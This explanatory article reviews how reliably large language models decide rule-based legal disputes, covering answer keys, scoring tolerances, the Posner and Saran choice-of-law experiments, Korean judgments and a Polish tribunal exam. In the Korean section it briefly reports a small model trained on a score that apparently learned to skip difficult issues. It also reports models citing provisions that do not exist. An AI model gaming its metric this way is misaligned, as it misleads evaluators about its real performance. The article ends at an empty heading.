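# Large language models as judges of rule-based legal disputes: how reliable are their verdicts?

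## What is a machine-issued verdict, and when can it be checked?

A machine-issued verdict is a large language model's decision on who wins a legal dispute or whether a claim succeeds. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to what users type, and one used to decide disputes is called an LLM judge. The user gives it the facts of the case and the governing law, then asks who wins and, where money is at stake, how much the loser must pay. The amount or date behind the decision is separate from the verdict, and a model can get one right and the other wrong.

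Private dispute resolution already uses such systems. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, describes an American Arbitration Association service in which an AI system takes the lead and a human reviews its output. He also distinguishes three qualities that people tend to conflate when they evaluate an AI judge, namely its accuracy, its consistency, and how easily a skilled advocate can sway it. Accuracy is probably the hardest to measure, because it requires a right answer for comparison, and many legal disputes have no answer that every competent lawyer would accept.

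### What goes in and what comes out

An LLM judge typically receives the facts, the law, both sides' arguments and instructions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 nearly a full case file for an invented car-accident suit. The file contained an earlier judge's findings of fact and conclusions of law, a memorandum from each party, and the complete text of the cases and statutes that the memoranda cited. A short instruction told the model to act as a federal district judge and decide which of two states' law governed the damages. The model received all of this at once and returned a decision with a brief opinion.

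Other researchers give models much less. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) supplied three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, then asked which party should prevail. The models often replied with a long legal analysis, so the researchers always sent a second message asking for the winner alone. Tax tests usually omit the arguments. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) gave models the statutes, a description of a taxpayer and a question about the tax due, and the answer was a single figure.

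In all of these set-ups, somebody else has already established the facts. The model hears no witnesses and does not have to decide whether a receipt is genuine. Whoever writes the summary of the facts can therefore influence the result, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme say their own summaries may have tilted some questions towards one side.

A model's working, meaning the steps it shows between the facts and the verdict, reads like a judge's explanation. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner cautioned that it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives actually drove its decision. Checking the working can still expose a mistake, such as a misquoted statute, but working with no visible errors does not prove that the model reached its verdict that way.

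Legal judgment prediction is easy to confuse with deciding a case. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) defines it as predicting a court's final order from the facts and claims. The input may look identical, but a prediction is scored by whether it matches the court's order, even if the court made a mistake. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) points out that scores for prediction and scores for applying statutes mean different things, since prediction scores often measure accuracy over a closed list of labels and a fixed body of data. A program that has learned how rarely courts grant a certain kind of claim may predict well without applying any law.

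The other source of confusion is the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge", which in computer science normally means a model that grades the answers of other models. Lee and colleagues use it this way. In their study, one model predicts a Korean court's ruling, and another grades how well the prediction dealt with the legal issues. The grading model does not decide a dispute, so it is not an LLM judge in the sense used here.

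### Rules, standards and structured disputes

Whether anyone can check a verdict depends heavily on whether the law behind it is a rule or a standard. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference with speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because a driver who goes faster has broken it whatever the circumstances. A law telling drivers to go "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. To apply it, someone has to look into the driving conditions and then judge what speed was reasonable.

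*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, which lawmakers give content before people act, from standards, which get their content afterwards. Rules therefore suit testing well, because the right answer to a question about the 65 limit exists before any judge, human or machine, considers the case.

In practice, rules and standards blend into each other, and Korobkin treats them as ends of a spectrum. A rule with definite exceptions is still a rule, though a complicated one. It begins to resemble a standard only when judges keep adding unpredictable exceptions. Part of a standard can also become a rule, for example if courts start to hold that an apartment without heating always fails a requirement of "habitable" housing. Tax law is a good example of complicated rules. In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek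 and Van Durme (2020) simplified nine sections of the US tax code for a test and still counted 50 provisions with an exception or a substitution, 55 that involve numerical reasoning and 62 that refer to time.

In a structured dispute, stated facts and written rules determine the outcome, or nearly determine it. A written rule such as the 65 speed limit can't settle a case if the driver and the police officer disagree about whether the radar gun worked. Researchers who want structured disputes therefore have to select or build them. Lee and colleagues kept only judgments whose final order the law determines, and left out cases such as criminal sentencing, where a judge may choose anything between, for example, six months and two years. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) likewise restricted *LegalBench*, a collection of 162 legal test tasks, to questions with objectively correct answers. Because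 of this selection, a high score on such tests is weak evidence of how reliably a model would judge a custody dispute or a negligence claim.

### An invented severance claim

In this invented case, a statute grants a dismissed employee one week's pay for each complete year of service and caps a week's pay at $700. The employee worked for 7 years and 11 months, earned $820 a week, and has already received $2,000 from the employer towards the sum due. The correct award is 7 × $700 − $2,000 = $2,900. The table compares this with three plausible mistakes.

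| Treatment of the case | Calculation | Award | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 × $700 − $2,000 | $2,900 | Claim succeeds |
| Counts 8 years | 8 × $700 − $2,000 | $3,600 | Claim succeeds |
| Ignores the cap | 7 × $820 − $2,000 | $3,740 | Claim succeeds |
| Leaves out the payment | 7 × $700 | $4,900 | Claim succeeds |

The right party wins every time, but the amount awarded is correct only once. A test that recorded only who won would give full marks to a model that ordered the employer to pay $2,000 too much.

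Each mistake also belongs to a different stage of the work. Leaving out the $2,000 payment is a failure in choosing the facts, because the payment was in the file but wasn't used in the calculation. Ignoring the cap is a failure in choosing the rule. Counting eight years is a failure in computing if the model interpreted the rule correctly, as counting only complete years, and rounded up anyway. If it misread "complete", the failure is in the rule stage instead, and the $3,600 figure doesn't show which happened. A model can also fail in reporting the result, by correctly calculating $2,900 and then stating a different sum in its last line or naming the wrong party as the winner.

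These four places correspond fairly closely to the five kinds of error that Guha and colleagues look for in a model's explanations: misstated rules, misstated facts, wrong outcomes, logical errors and arithmetic errors. The last two both fall under computing here.

Each mistake in the table leaves the verdict unchanged only because the correct award is well above zero. Suppose the employer had already paid $5,000. The statute entitles the employee to $4,900 in total, so nothing more is due and the claim fails. Counting eight years now produces an award of $600, ignoring the cap produces $740, and leaving out the payment produces $4,900 as before. Each mistake turns a losing claim into a winning one. How much we can infer about the calculation from a bare verdict therefore depends on how close the case is to the line between winning and losing.

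### Four kinds of answer key

An answer key is the answer against which researchers score a verdict. For the severance claim, it is a computed result, obtained with a short sum. Holzenberger and colleagues produced theirs on a larger scale by translating their tax provisions and test cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, so that a program could work out the tax in each case. Researchers can use such a key to check whether an amount is right to the dollar, but not whether the programmers read the law correctly. Holzenberger and colleagues also note that their simplified statutes give different answers from the tax code in force.

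Computed answer keys sometimes contain errors. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public tests of rule application. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, the program that computed the answer key skipped an instruction to enter zero if a certain subtraction gave zero or less. For one taxpayer, the key gave a refund of $387 instead of a bill of $703, so a model that followed the form was marked wrong. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 answers.

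They also found a program that reached an accepted answer through two mistakes. A taxpayer, Alice, was entitled to one $2,000 exemption for herself and one for her dependent father. The program counted the father twice and Alice not at all. This gave the same $4,000 total, so a check on the final tax could not have caught the mistakes.

Court rulings have the advantage of coming from real disputes. Lee and colleagues assembled 24,406 Korean judgments, and a model gets credit for the final order only if it matches the court's exactly. This measures agreement with a court, but Posner and Saran point out that in real cases it is often unclear what the legally correct outcome is, let alone whether the judge reached it. Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, since most disputes end without a published opinion, and the opinion may have been in the model's training data, a problem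 known as contamination.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme show how much agreement with a court's decision can differ from correctness. They deliberately chose appeals on which the judges had split, and defined the right answer as the side that won. A model that disagrees with the majority in such a case still agrees with at least one federal judge, so they did not expect accuracy near 100%.

Experts can mark the reasoning as well as the result. Guha and colleagues wrote an answer guide for each task of this type, listing the inferences an explanation should contain. An explanation that only restates the rule and the facts and gives the right outcome counts as correct but earns no credit for analysis. Lee and colleagues give a similar example from insurance law, where two answers may both predict that the court will dismiss a claim, but only one examines whether the accident met the conditions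 of the policy.

Experts can disagree, but two groups of Korean lawyers agreed closely when they marked the same 44 answers for Lee and colleagues. They scored 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually ask for at least 0.67. The lawyers' agreement is good evidence that the marking scheme was clear, but not that it was legally right, since its contents came from the court's own judgment. Lawyers' time is also expensive, and 44 answers is a small sample.

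In an experimental design, researchers write a case whose outcome under the law is known, then vary the details. The car-accident suit that Posner and Saran used came from an earlier experiment on human judges by Klerman and Spamann. In the Wyoming version, a rule requires the court to use the law of the state where the accident happened. In the South Dakota version, a standard requires the court to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to mean the state where both parties lived. Moving the accident across the state line should change the answer, but making the plaintiff more likeable should not. This design is well suited to showing which details affect a verdict, which a collection of real rulings can hardly do.

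The marking depends on the designers' reading of the law, and Posner and Saran doubt that reading for South Dakota. They think that state's standard lets a judge depart from the law of the parties' home state for a variety of reasons, so some judges who were marked wrong may have been using their discretion. This objection doesn't apply to the Wyoming half of the experiment, which uses a plain rule.

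### Scoring the answer

Checking a verdict against an answer key requires a rule for how closely they must match. Under exact match, an amount or date counts as correct only if it equals the key after any stated rounding. Jurayj and colleagues round to the nearest dollar. Tolerance scoring also accepts answers within a set margin of the key. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test in which models fill in US tax returns, reports both a strict score that requires every evaluated line to match and a lenient score that allows each line to be off by up to $5.

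Holzenberger and colleagues set a far wider margin, which they modelled on the tax code's own definition of a substantial understatement. If *y* is the true tax and *ŷ* the model's answer, the answer counts as correct when

|*y* − *ŷ*| / max(0.1*y*, 5000) < 1,

that is, when the error is smaller than 10% of the tax or $5,000, whichever is larger. At the median answer in their data, $17,400, an error of more than a quarter still passes. In the severance case all three wrong awards would pass, because the largest error is $2,000. A score within a tolerance means little until one knows how large the tolerance is beside the sums in dispute.

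Scoring software can fail too. LegalBench's scorer for its tax questions accepted answers within roughly 10% of the answer key, but it deleted decimal points first, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. When Xiao and Cai fixed the scorer and reran it on the same responses, the share of answers it accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

Stability is how consistently a model reaches the same verdict when asked the identical question repeatedly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure it as the share of attempts that produce the most frequent answer. If a model picks one party 14 times out of 20, its stability on that question is 70%. With only two possible answers, the figure cannot fall below 50%. Stability differs from confidence, which is how certain a model is of a single answer. Stable answers can still be wrong. For example, a model that omits the cap on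 every attempt will award $3,740 each time. The amount can also vary when the verdict is stable, since a model could find for the employee every time but vary among the four awards in the table.

A system may also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer, usually so that a person decides instead. Some of the systems that Jurayj and colleagues tested had the model write a program to calculate the tax, and abstained if the program failed to run properly or took longer than ten seconds. A stricter version made two separate attempts and abstained unless they agreed. The researchers counted abstentions separately from errors and charged $270 for each one, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes. Without a separate count, the scores would be misleading, because a system that always abstains never makes a mistake. Requiring two attempts to agree is useful but imperfect. If both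 ignore the cap, both arrive at $3,740, and the system issues the wrong award.

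## Do models follow a clear legal rule more faithfully than human judges?

The best models follow a clear rule more faithfully than human judges do, at least in the car-accident suit described earlier. Posner and Saran had GPT-5 decide the suit 200 times, and it chose the legally correct state's law every time. The 61 US federal judges who had decided the same suit in an earlier experiment were right 52% of the time. However, only 13 of those judges were applying a clear rule, and 10 of the 13 got it right. The other 48 were applying a standard, so it is harder to say what counts as a mistake.

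### The car-accident suit

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, wrote the suit for human judges. Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a crash while a friend is driving, and she sues him. An earlier judge set her non-economic damages, which compensate for harms other than financial losses, at $750,000: $500,000 for pain and suffering, $200,000 for loss of enjoyment of life and $50,000 for scarring. The judge in the current suit only has to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which caps non-economic damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which has no cap. Kansas law would reduce these damages by $500,000.

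Klerman and Spamann varied three details, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The court sits either in Wyoming, which has an accident-site rule, or in South Dakota, which has a "most significant relationship" standard. The accident happens in Kansas and both parties live in Nebraska, or the reverse. Either the plaintiff or the defendant is more sympathetic; a party might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another.

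In one condition, a sympathetic plaintiff, Parker, sues in Wyoming over an accident in Kansas. Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened, so Kansas law governs, and its cap reduces her award from $750,000 to $250,000. Her good character doesn't affect this result, nor does the fact that both parties lived in Nebraska. Their residence would matter in a South Dakota court. On the designers' reading of South Dakota's standard, Nebraska law would govern and she would receive the full $750,000.

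Since sympathy never changes the correct answer, the eight conditions contain four legal questions. The table combines the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions of each.

| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Correct law | Parker receives | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
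| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges followed the rule in 77% of cases and the standard in 46%. The 77% is very uncertain because it represents only 10 out of 13, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 95%. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges or on GPT-5.

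### Where the judges went wrong

The judges seem to have cared more about the amount at stake than about who the parties were. When the law gave Parker full compensation, 23 of 33 judges followed it, but only 9 of 28 did when it imposed the cap. Posner and Saran call this cap aversion and suggest that the judges were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Klerman and Spamann also found that judges tended to favor the traditional law of the accident site, even when they were supposed to apply the standard. In the last row of the table, the accident happened in Nebraska, which has no cap, so both tendencies lead to the same wrong answer. That row accounts for 17 of the judges' 29 errors. In *Bias in Choice of Law*, Klerman found some pro-plaintiff bias in a large database of real vehicle-accident cases, but a bias in the outcomes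 doesn't reveal the motive.

The judges' written opinions suggest that many of them misunderstood the law. South Dakota's standard depends on where the parties lived when the accident happened. In the story, the defendant moves away afterwards, and 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who erred reasoned that the parties lived in different states. But the two Wyoming judges who refused to apply the cap openly invoked a "public policy exception" to the accident-site rule, so even under this rule, a judge who disliked the result had a little room to avoid it.

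### Results for other models

Posner and Saran gave the same suit to seven other models, with mixed results.

| Model | Followed the law | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No errors |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No errors |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Did better under the rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Erred only under the standard |
| o4-mini | 79% | Accuracy varied with the accident's location |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Did better under the rule, tended to avoid the cap |
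| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Tended to avoid the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always right under the standard, always wrong under the rule |

GPT-4.1 applied the law of the state where both parties lived, whichever court was hearing the case. This was always correct in South Dakota and always incorrect in Wyoming, even though the model had the text of Wyoming's law in its input. Its verdict never varied within any of the eight conditions, but half of its verdicts were wrong. If the accident happened in Kansas, a Wyoming court that relied on GPT-4.1 would have ordered the driver to pay $750,000 instead of $250,000. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may treat the law of the parties' shared home as correct regardless of the governing doctrine.

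GPT-4o's mistakes look more like the judges'. All 21 came in South Dakota cases where the law required the cap, which is also where the judges did worst. In 12 of the 21, the model made the same error as the judges about when to determine the parties' homes. Seven of its wrong opinions mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap, but none of the 17 judges who erred in those conditions did. Posner and Saran also read GPT-5's opinions and found them all clear and accurate.

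Posner and Saran attribute much of the difference between models to reasoning, meaning that some models work through intermediate steps before they answer. The pattern is rough, since GPT-4o is not a reasoning model but beat two models that they classify as reasoning models. "AI follows the law" is too broad a conclusion, because on the same file one model made no errors and another ignored the rule completely.

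### The earlier war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026) began this line of work in *Judge AI*, giving GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had used in an experiment with 31 US federal judges, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The appeal closely follows a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court has convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes because he supported an army that committed them. The legal question is whether the prosecution must prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

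Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received a precedent that required specific direction, which favored overturning the conviction, and the other half received one that did not, which favored upholding it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld the two men's convictions at rates that differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn report that when the same researchers gave the case to 91 law students, the students' decisions depended instead on the law and not on sympathy.

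GPT-4o behaved like the students. Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times. When the precedent favored upholding the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld it in all 25 runs, while 40% of the judges did so.

GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully when the precedent favored reversal. Such a precedent lowered the share of convictions it upheld from 98% to about 76%. Posner and Saran think the model may be biased towards upholding because appeal courts uphold most decisions. The precedent was also only persuasive, so a judge was free to reject it. For both reasons, the war-crimes study is weaker evidence of how faithfully models follow a clear rule than the Wyoming cases are.

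Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, it dismissed the defendant's good conduct as irrelevant. When they told it to adopt legal realism, a school of thought that stresses the influence of morality and policy on judges, it gave moral and policy reasons for the same verdict as before. Sympathy affected its decisions only when they gave it the role of a legal scholar reviewing the trial court's decision. In that role, it was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic man, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

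When Posner and Saran reran the experiment on newer models, 12 of the 14 runs gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some newer models did respond to sympathy, though not always in the same direction. They suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathy cues because it could not take in the longest documents and worked from summaries of them. This explanation is doubtful because the details about the defendant's character were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

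Critics objected that a war-crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's normal work. The car-accident suit was partly a response to that objection, and it is the better evidence about structured disputes.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

Even the car-accident suit leaves out most of what makes judging difficult. The earlier judge had already found the facts and stated what Parker would receive under each state's law. GPT-5 did not have to find the law or calculate anything. It only had to choose between two memoranda, one of which always argued for the correct answer, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

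The human judges were also at a disadvantage because they had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Klerman and Spamann link their result to the absence of outside checks such as appeals and public scrutiny. In real cases, judges probably follow choice-of-law rules more than 52% of the time. But the low figure is consistent with other experiments. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed the few that directly test the law's effect on decisions and found the effect "puzzlingly weak".

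Another problem is that the 200 runs of GPT-5 all come from one model and differ because of randomness in how it generates text, so they are not equivalent to 200 judges. Posner and Saran accept this criticism and compare the runs to repeated answers from one person, but reply that they aimed to measure the model's average response. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the perfect score strong evidence that GPT-5 handles these four legal questions reliably and much weaker evidence about how it would handle other rules. GPT-4.1, for example, would have looked flawless if Klerman and Spamann had written only the South Dakota half. Posner and Saran added other models to get more variety, which helps show how far the result depends on GPT-5 but doesn't add any new disputes.

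When researchers change one detail of a case, a model may assume other details that it associates with the change, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of that one detail. To test for this, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and that they had deliberately specified the court, the accident's location and the parties' characters. GPT-5 again followed the law every time.

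### Had GPT-5 seen the answers?

GPT-5's training data could have distorted the results. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment, and GPT-5 might have learned this in training. Posner and Saran gave it the case file and asked whether Kansas had a cap. It answered yes each time, in line with the file. They also gave it the opening of the 2019 decision and asked it to continue the passage, then tried a fill-in-the-blank version, and it failed both tests.

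Second, GPT-5 might have been trained on Klerman and Spamann's article and learned which answers the designers considered correct. Posner and Saran showed it the full materials and asked which academic project they came from. It could not identify the project, and several times it confidently named the wrong scholar, Cass Sunstein.

The question about the cap is the most convincing of these checks because it directly tests whether the model relies on the law in the file. The others are weaker because a model can fail to recite a text or name its source and still have learned from it. But contamination doesn't easily explain the overall results, since GPT-4.1 got every Wyoming case wrong. In the war-crimes study, Posner and Saran add that a model with the earlier papers in its training data would have no obvious reason to copy the students instead of the judges.

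### How many of the judges were really wrong?

The 52% figure depends heavily on how the designers read South Dakota's standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that reading. Under that standard, courts consider where the injury occurred, where the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centered. According to an official comment, a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship when damages are at issue, which leaves room for exceptions. One judge who chose Kansas listed the accident, the car rental and Parker's medical treatment in that state, and called the shared Nebraska home "trivial" by comparison.

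The judges score much higher if one accepts Posner and Saran's doubt. If South Dakota law permitted either answer, 58 of the 61 judges (95%) stayed within the law. That figure is too generous, because the 14 judges who used the wrong date to determine the parties' homes were not exercising discretion. Treating only the other 12 South Dakota "errors" as permissible gives 44 of 61, or 72%. GPT-5 still does better, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline result.

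The design also makes it hard to tell whether rules constrain judges more than standards do, because the laws of Wyoming and South Dakota differ in content as well as form. One favors the accident site and the other the shared home. Judges may have followed Wyoming's law more often because it was a rule, or because they preferred its result.

### Formalism, realism and justice

So far, this section has counted departures from the law as errors, which fits formalism, the view that judges should apply the rules and precedents whatever they think of the result. Legal realists argue that judges do depart from them for moral and policy reasons, and that the law often works better because of it. If the realists are right, GPT-5's perfect score could be a defect.

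The damage cap is a good test of the argument. Its defenders say juries are tempted to overcompensate for harms that are hard to value. But a cap also denies full compensation to the people with the worst injuries, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down such caps. A judge who avoided the Kansas cap in 2018 was resisting a law that the state's highest court soon held unconstitutional. Still, the Kansas court removed the cap for everyone, in a public ruling based on the right to a jury trial, while a judge who quietly chooses Nebraska law helps one plaintiff and leaves the next with a smaller award for the same injury.

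Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's resemblance to law students counts against it. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This argument isn't decisive, because students who lack the experience to run a trial or assess a witness may still be good at applying a precedent to agreed facts. The students' agreement with the model doesn't show that the judges decided this kind of question better.

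Many judges would also reject the realist defense of their conduct. In *Cyber-U*, Norton and Rapoport discuss the war-crimes study. Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, says there that she is bound by the law. If it compels her to create a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it". She may add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge a higher court to reconsider. The experiments give some reason to doubt her account of how she decides, but it also describes a way to object to a rule without disobeying it.

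The realist case is weakest where judges conceal what influenced them. In the war-crimes experiment, none of the written opinions mentioned the defendant's character, although it strongly affected the outcomes. A losing party can't challenge a reason on appeal if the judge never gave it. The two Wyoming judges who invoked the public policy exception are easier to defend, because a higher court could read their argument and decide whether the exception applied.

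Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, provided that society broadly agrees that the rules should be applied mechanically and that human judges can review the results. They want humans to keep the final say because that agreement can break down, as it did over damage caps in many states.

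## How often do models match what real courts and examiners decide?

Models match real courts and examiners much less reliably than GPT-5 followed the law in the car-accident suit. The best of 12 models scored 5.71 out of 10 on 300 Korean judgments. All three models that took the written exam for members of a Polish procurement tribunal failed.

These results are harder to interpret than the experiment's, because a model can disagree with a court without making a legal mistake. The evidence may conflict, and a judge who heard the witnesses may have believed one of them for good reasons that a summary leaves out. The law may also leave the judge a choice.

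Sometimes the court is wrong. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites official statistics showing that Chinese appeal courts reversed about 10% to 11% of the cases they decided from 2021 to 2023. In those cases, a model that agreed with the trial court would be scored as correct against the first judgment but wrong against the second. The reversal rate is only a rough measure of error, though. Chinese appeal courts can hear new evidence, so the first judgment may have been right on the evidence the trial court had, and nobody reviews the mistakes in cases where neither side appeals.

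### Korean judgments, issue by issue

Lee and colleagues screened out discretionary judgments by searching for terms such as "negligence rate", but couldn't screen out cases with conflicting evidence. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued for payment after a man died. The insurer had to pay only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. A paramedic's report suggested he had choked, which would be an external cause, but other facts pointed to an existing medical condition, and the court dismissed the claim.

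The researchers converted each judgment into a tree of issues, with the claim at the top and the questions that decide it below. Each question came with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. The models saw only the facts and what the claimant asked for, so they had to identify the issues and recall the law themselves, which GPT-5 didn't have to do in the car-accident suit.

An answer can earn 10 points, with five for the final order, two for mentioning the issues that the court addressed and three for deciding those issues as the court did. Under the marking guide, if the court granted part of a claim, the answer must give the same amount, the same start date for interest and the same form of payment. In the severance case, an award of $3,600 would fail, as would $2,900 with interest from the wrong day.

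Scoring the issues separately can reveal mistakes that the final order hides. The table shows a simplified, invented version of the insurance case.

| Question | Court | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Was the death sudden? | Yes | No |
| Was the cause external? | No | Yes |
| Does the policy cover the death? | No | No |
| Final order | Claim dismissed | Claim dismissed |

The model reaches the right order because its two mistakes cancel out. Under the Korean scheme, it gets 8 points out of 10: 5 for the order, 2 for mentioning all three issues and 1 for deciding one of them correctly. That is a generous mark for an answer that gets the other two issues wrong. If another claimant's relative had died suddenly from an external cause, the same misreading of "sudden" would lead the model to wrongly deny the claim.

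A model can also reach a wrong verdict after partly correct reasoning. In another of the Korean cases, a company settled its debt to one creditor in a way that left less for the others. The law lets the other creditors cancel such a deal if three conditions are met. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified all three, while EXAONE-3.5-32B identified only one. Both correctly concluded that the deal was fraudulent but wrongly ordered the favored creditor to pay the claimant directly, so they would get the same score if only the final order counted.

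GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 5.71. The score combines points for the order with points for the issues, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 reached the right order 57% of the time. All the models did worse on cases with more issues.

Lee and colleagues describe two main kinds of error. In a deduction error, the model addresses the right issue but draws the wrong conclusion from the facts, as OpenAI's o3 did when it relied on the paramedic's report and concluded that the man had choked. In a decomposition error, the model never identifies the questions that decide the issue. A small EXAONE model did this in the insurance case when it didn't list the three conditions for an insured accident.

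When a model missed or misjudged the narrower issues in the tree, it was much more likely to get the broader issue wrong, and misjudging them raised that risk more than missing them. This may explain why, when the researchers trained a small model to maximize its score, it decided more issues correctly but mentioned fewer of them. It probably learned to avoid the difficult ones.

Models make some of the errors because they don't know the relevant law. When the researchers supplied the statutes and precedents that the court had cited, the three models' scores rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Even a 1.3-point gain would raise GPT-4.1's score only to about 7. Supplying the results of an ordinary keyword search also raised scores by about 0.4 points, though the search found only about 4% of the right citations. The researchers suggest that seeing any legal text may prompt a model to reason more like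 a lawyer.

### The Polish exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take an exam that includes 50 multiple-choice questions and a two-hour written judgment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave the 2025 exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. The models had the normal time limits but, unlike human candidates, could search a database of legislation, commentary and past rulings. The official examiners marked the answers.

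GPT-4.1 got 74% of the multiple-choice questions right and Bielik got 70%. Claude ran out of time after 30 questions, 20 of which it answered correctly. The examiners had expected more than 90%.

The written judgment went much worse. A pass requires at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the same three judgments, using criteria from the examiners' documents and a list of correct answers. (The "judge" in the paper's title is this kind of grading model.)

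| Model | Total from examiners | Total from GPT-4o | Legal provisions, examiners | Legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37/100 | 88/100 | 0/30 | 28/30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30/100 | 90/100 | 0/30 | 28/30 |
| Bielik | 8/100 | 85/100 | 0/30 | 28/30 |

GPT-4o passed all three judgments comfortably and barely distinguished between them. It disagreed most with the examiners about how the judgments chose and applied legal provisions, where the examiners found irrelevant citations and provisions that do not exist. Fluent writing probably helped the models, since even the examiners first thought the judgments looked formally correct. They said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

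Automatic marking worked better in the Korean study, where the GPT and Gemini graders agreed with lawyers at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 to 0.74. The graders answered narrow questions about one issue at a time. When Lee and colleagues asked for a single overall score instead, the graders agreed less with one another. The grader that produced the Korean scores was still more lenient than the lawyers, so the reported score of 5.71 may be slightly too high.

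Karp and colleagues report that factual correctness averaged 72% across the models while legal reasoning accuracy was below 40%, but they don't explain how they calculated either figure. The 72% equals the average score on the two completed multiple-choice tests, possibly by coincidence. It can't come from the examiners' marks for factual analysis, which were 5, 8 and 4 out of 30. The examiners' marks are better evidence, and they also support the broad conclusion that the models could recall law much better than they could apply it.

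The exam also gives more weight to the legal analysis than to the outcome, so its scores don't measure how often a model reaches the right verdict. The examiners considered Claude's decision largely correct but its reasoning badly flawed. They gave GPT-4.1 a higher total even though they found its decision flawed. If they had scored only which party each model ruled for, the two models might have ranked the other way round.

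The marks should be treated with caution because each model wrote only one judgment about one case, and the examiners knew that an AI had written it. They insisted that this didn't affect their marking because the judgments were so far below those of human candidates. That may be true, but confirming it would require blind marking.

The models did much better when they only had to extract formal details. On a separate set of 101 cases, GPT-4.1 averaged about 98% accuracy at extracting details such as filing dates, fees and the number of outside companies that had joined the case. These are short answers that a person can check against the file, unlike a judgment about whether a contracting authority should have asked a bidder for a missing document.

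Stronger models have appeared since both studies, but long legal tasks remain difficult. *LegalReasonBench*, a test made by the company micro1, scores the work on each legal matter against separate criteria. In its original results, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.6%, and no model met every criterion on any matter.

### Closeness to the average judge

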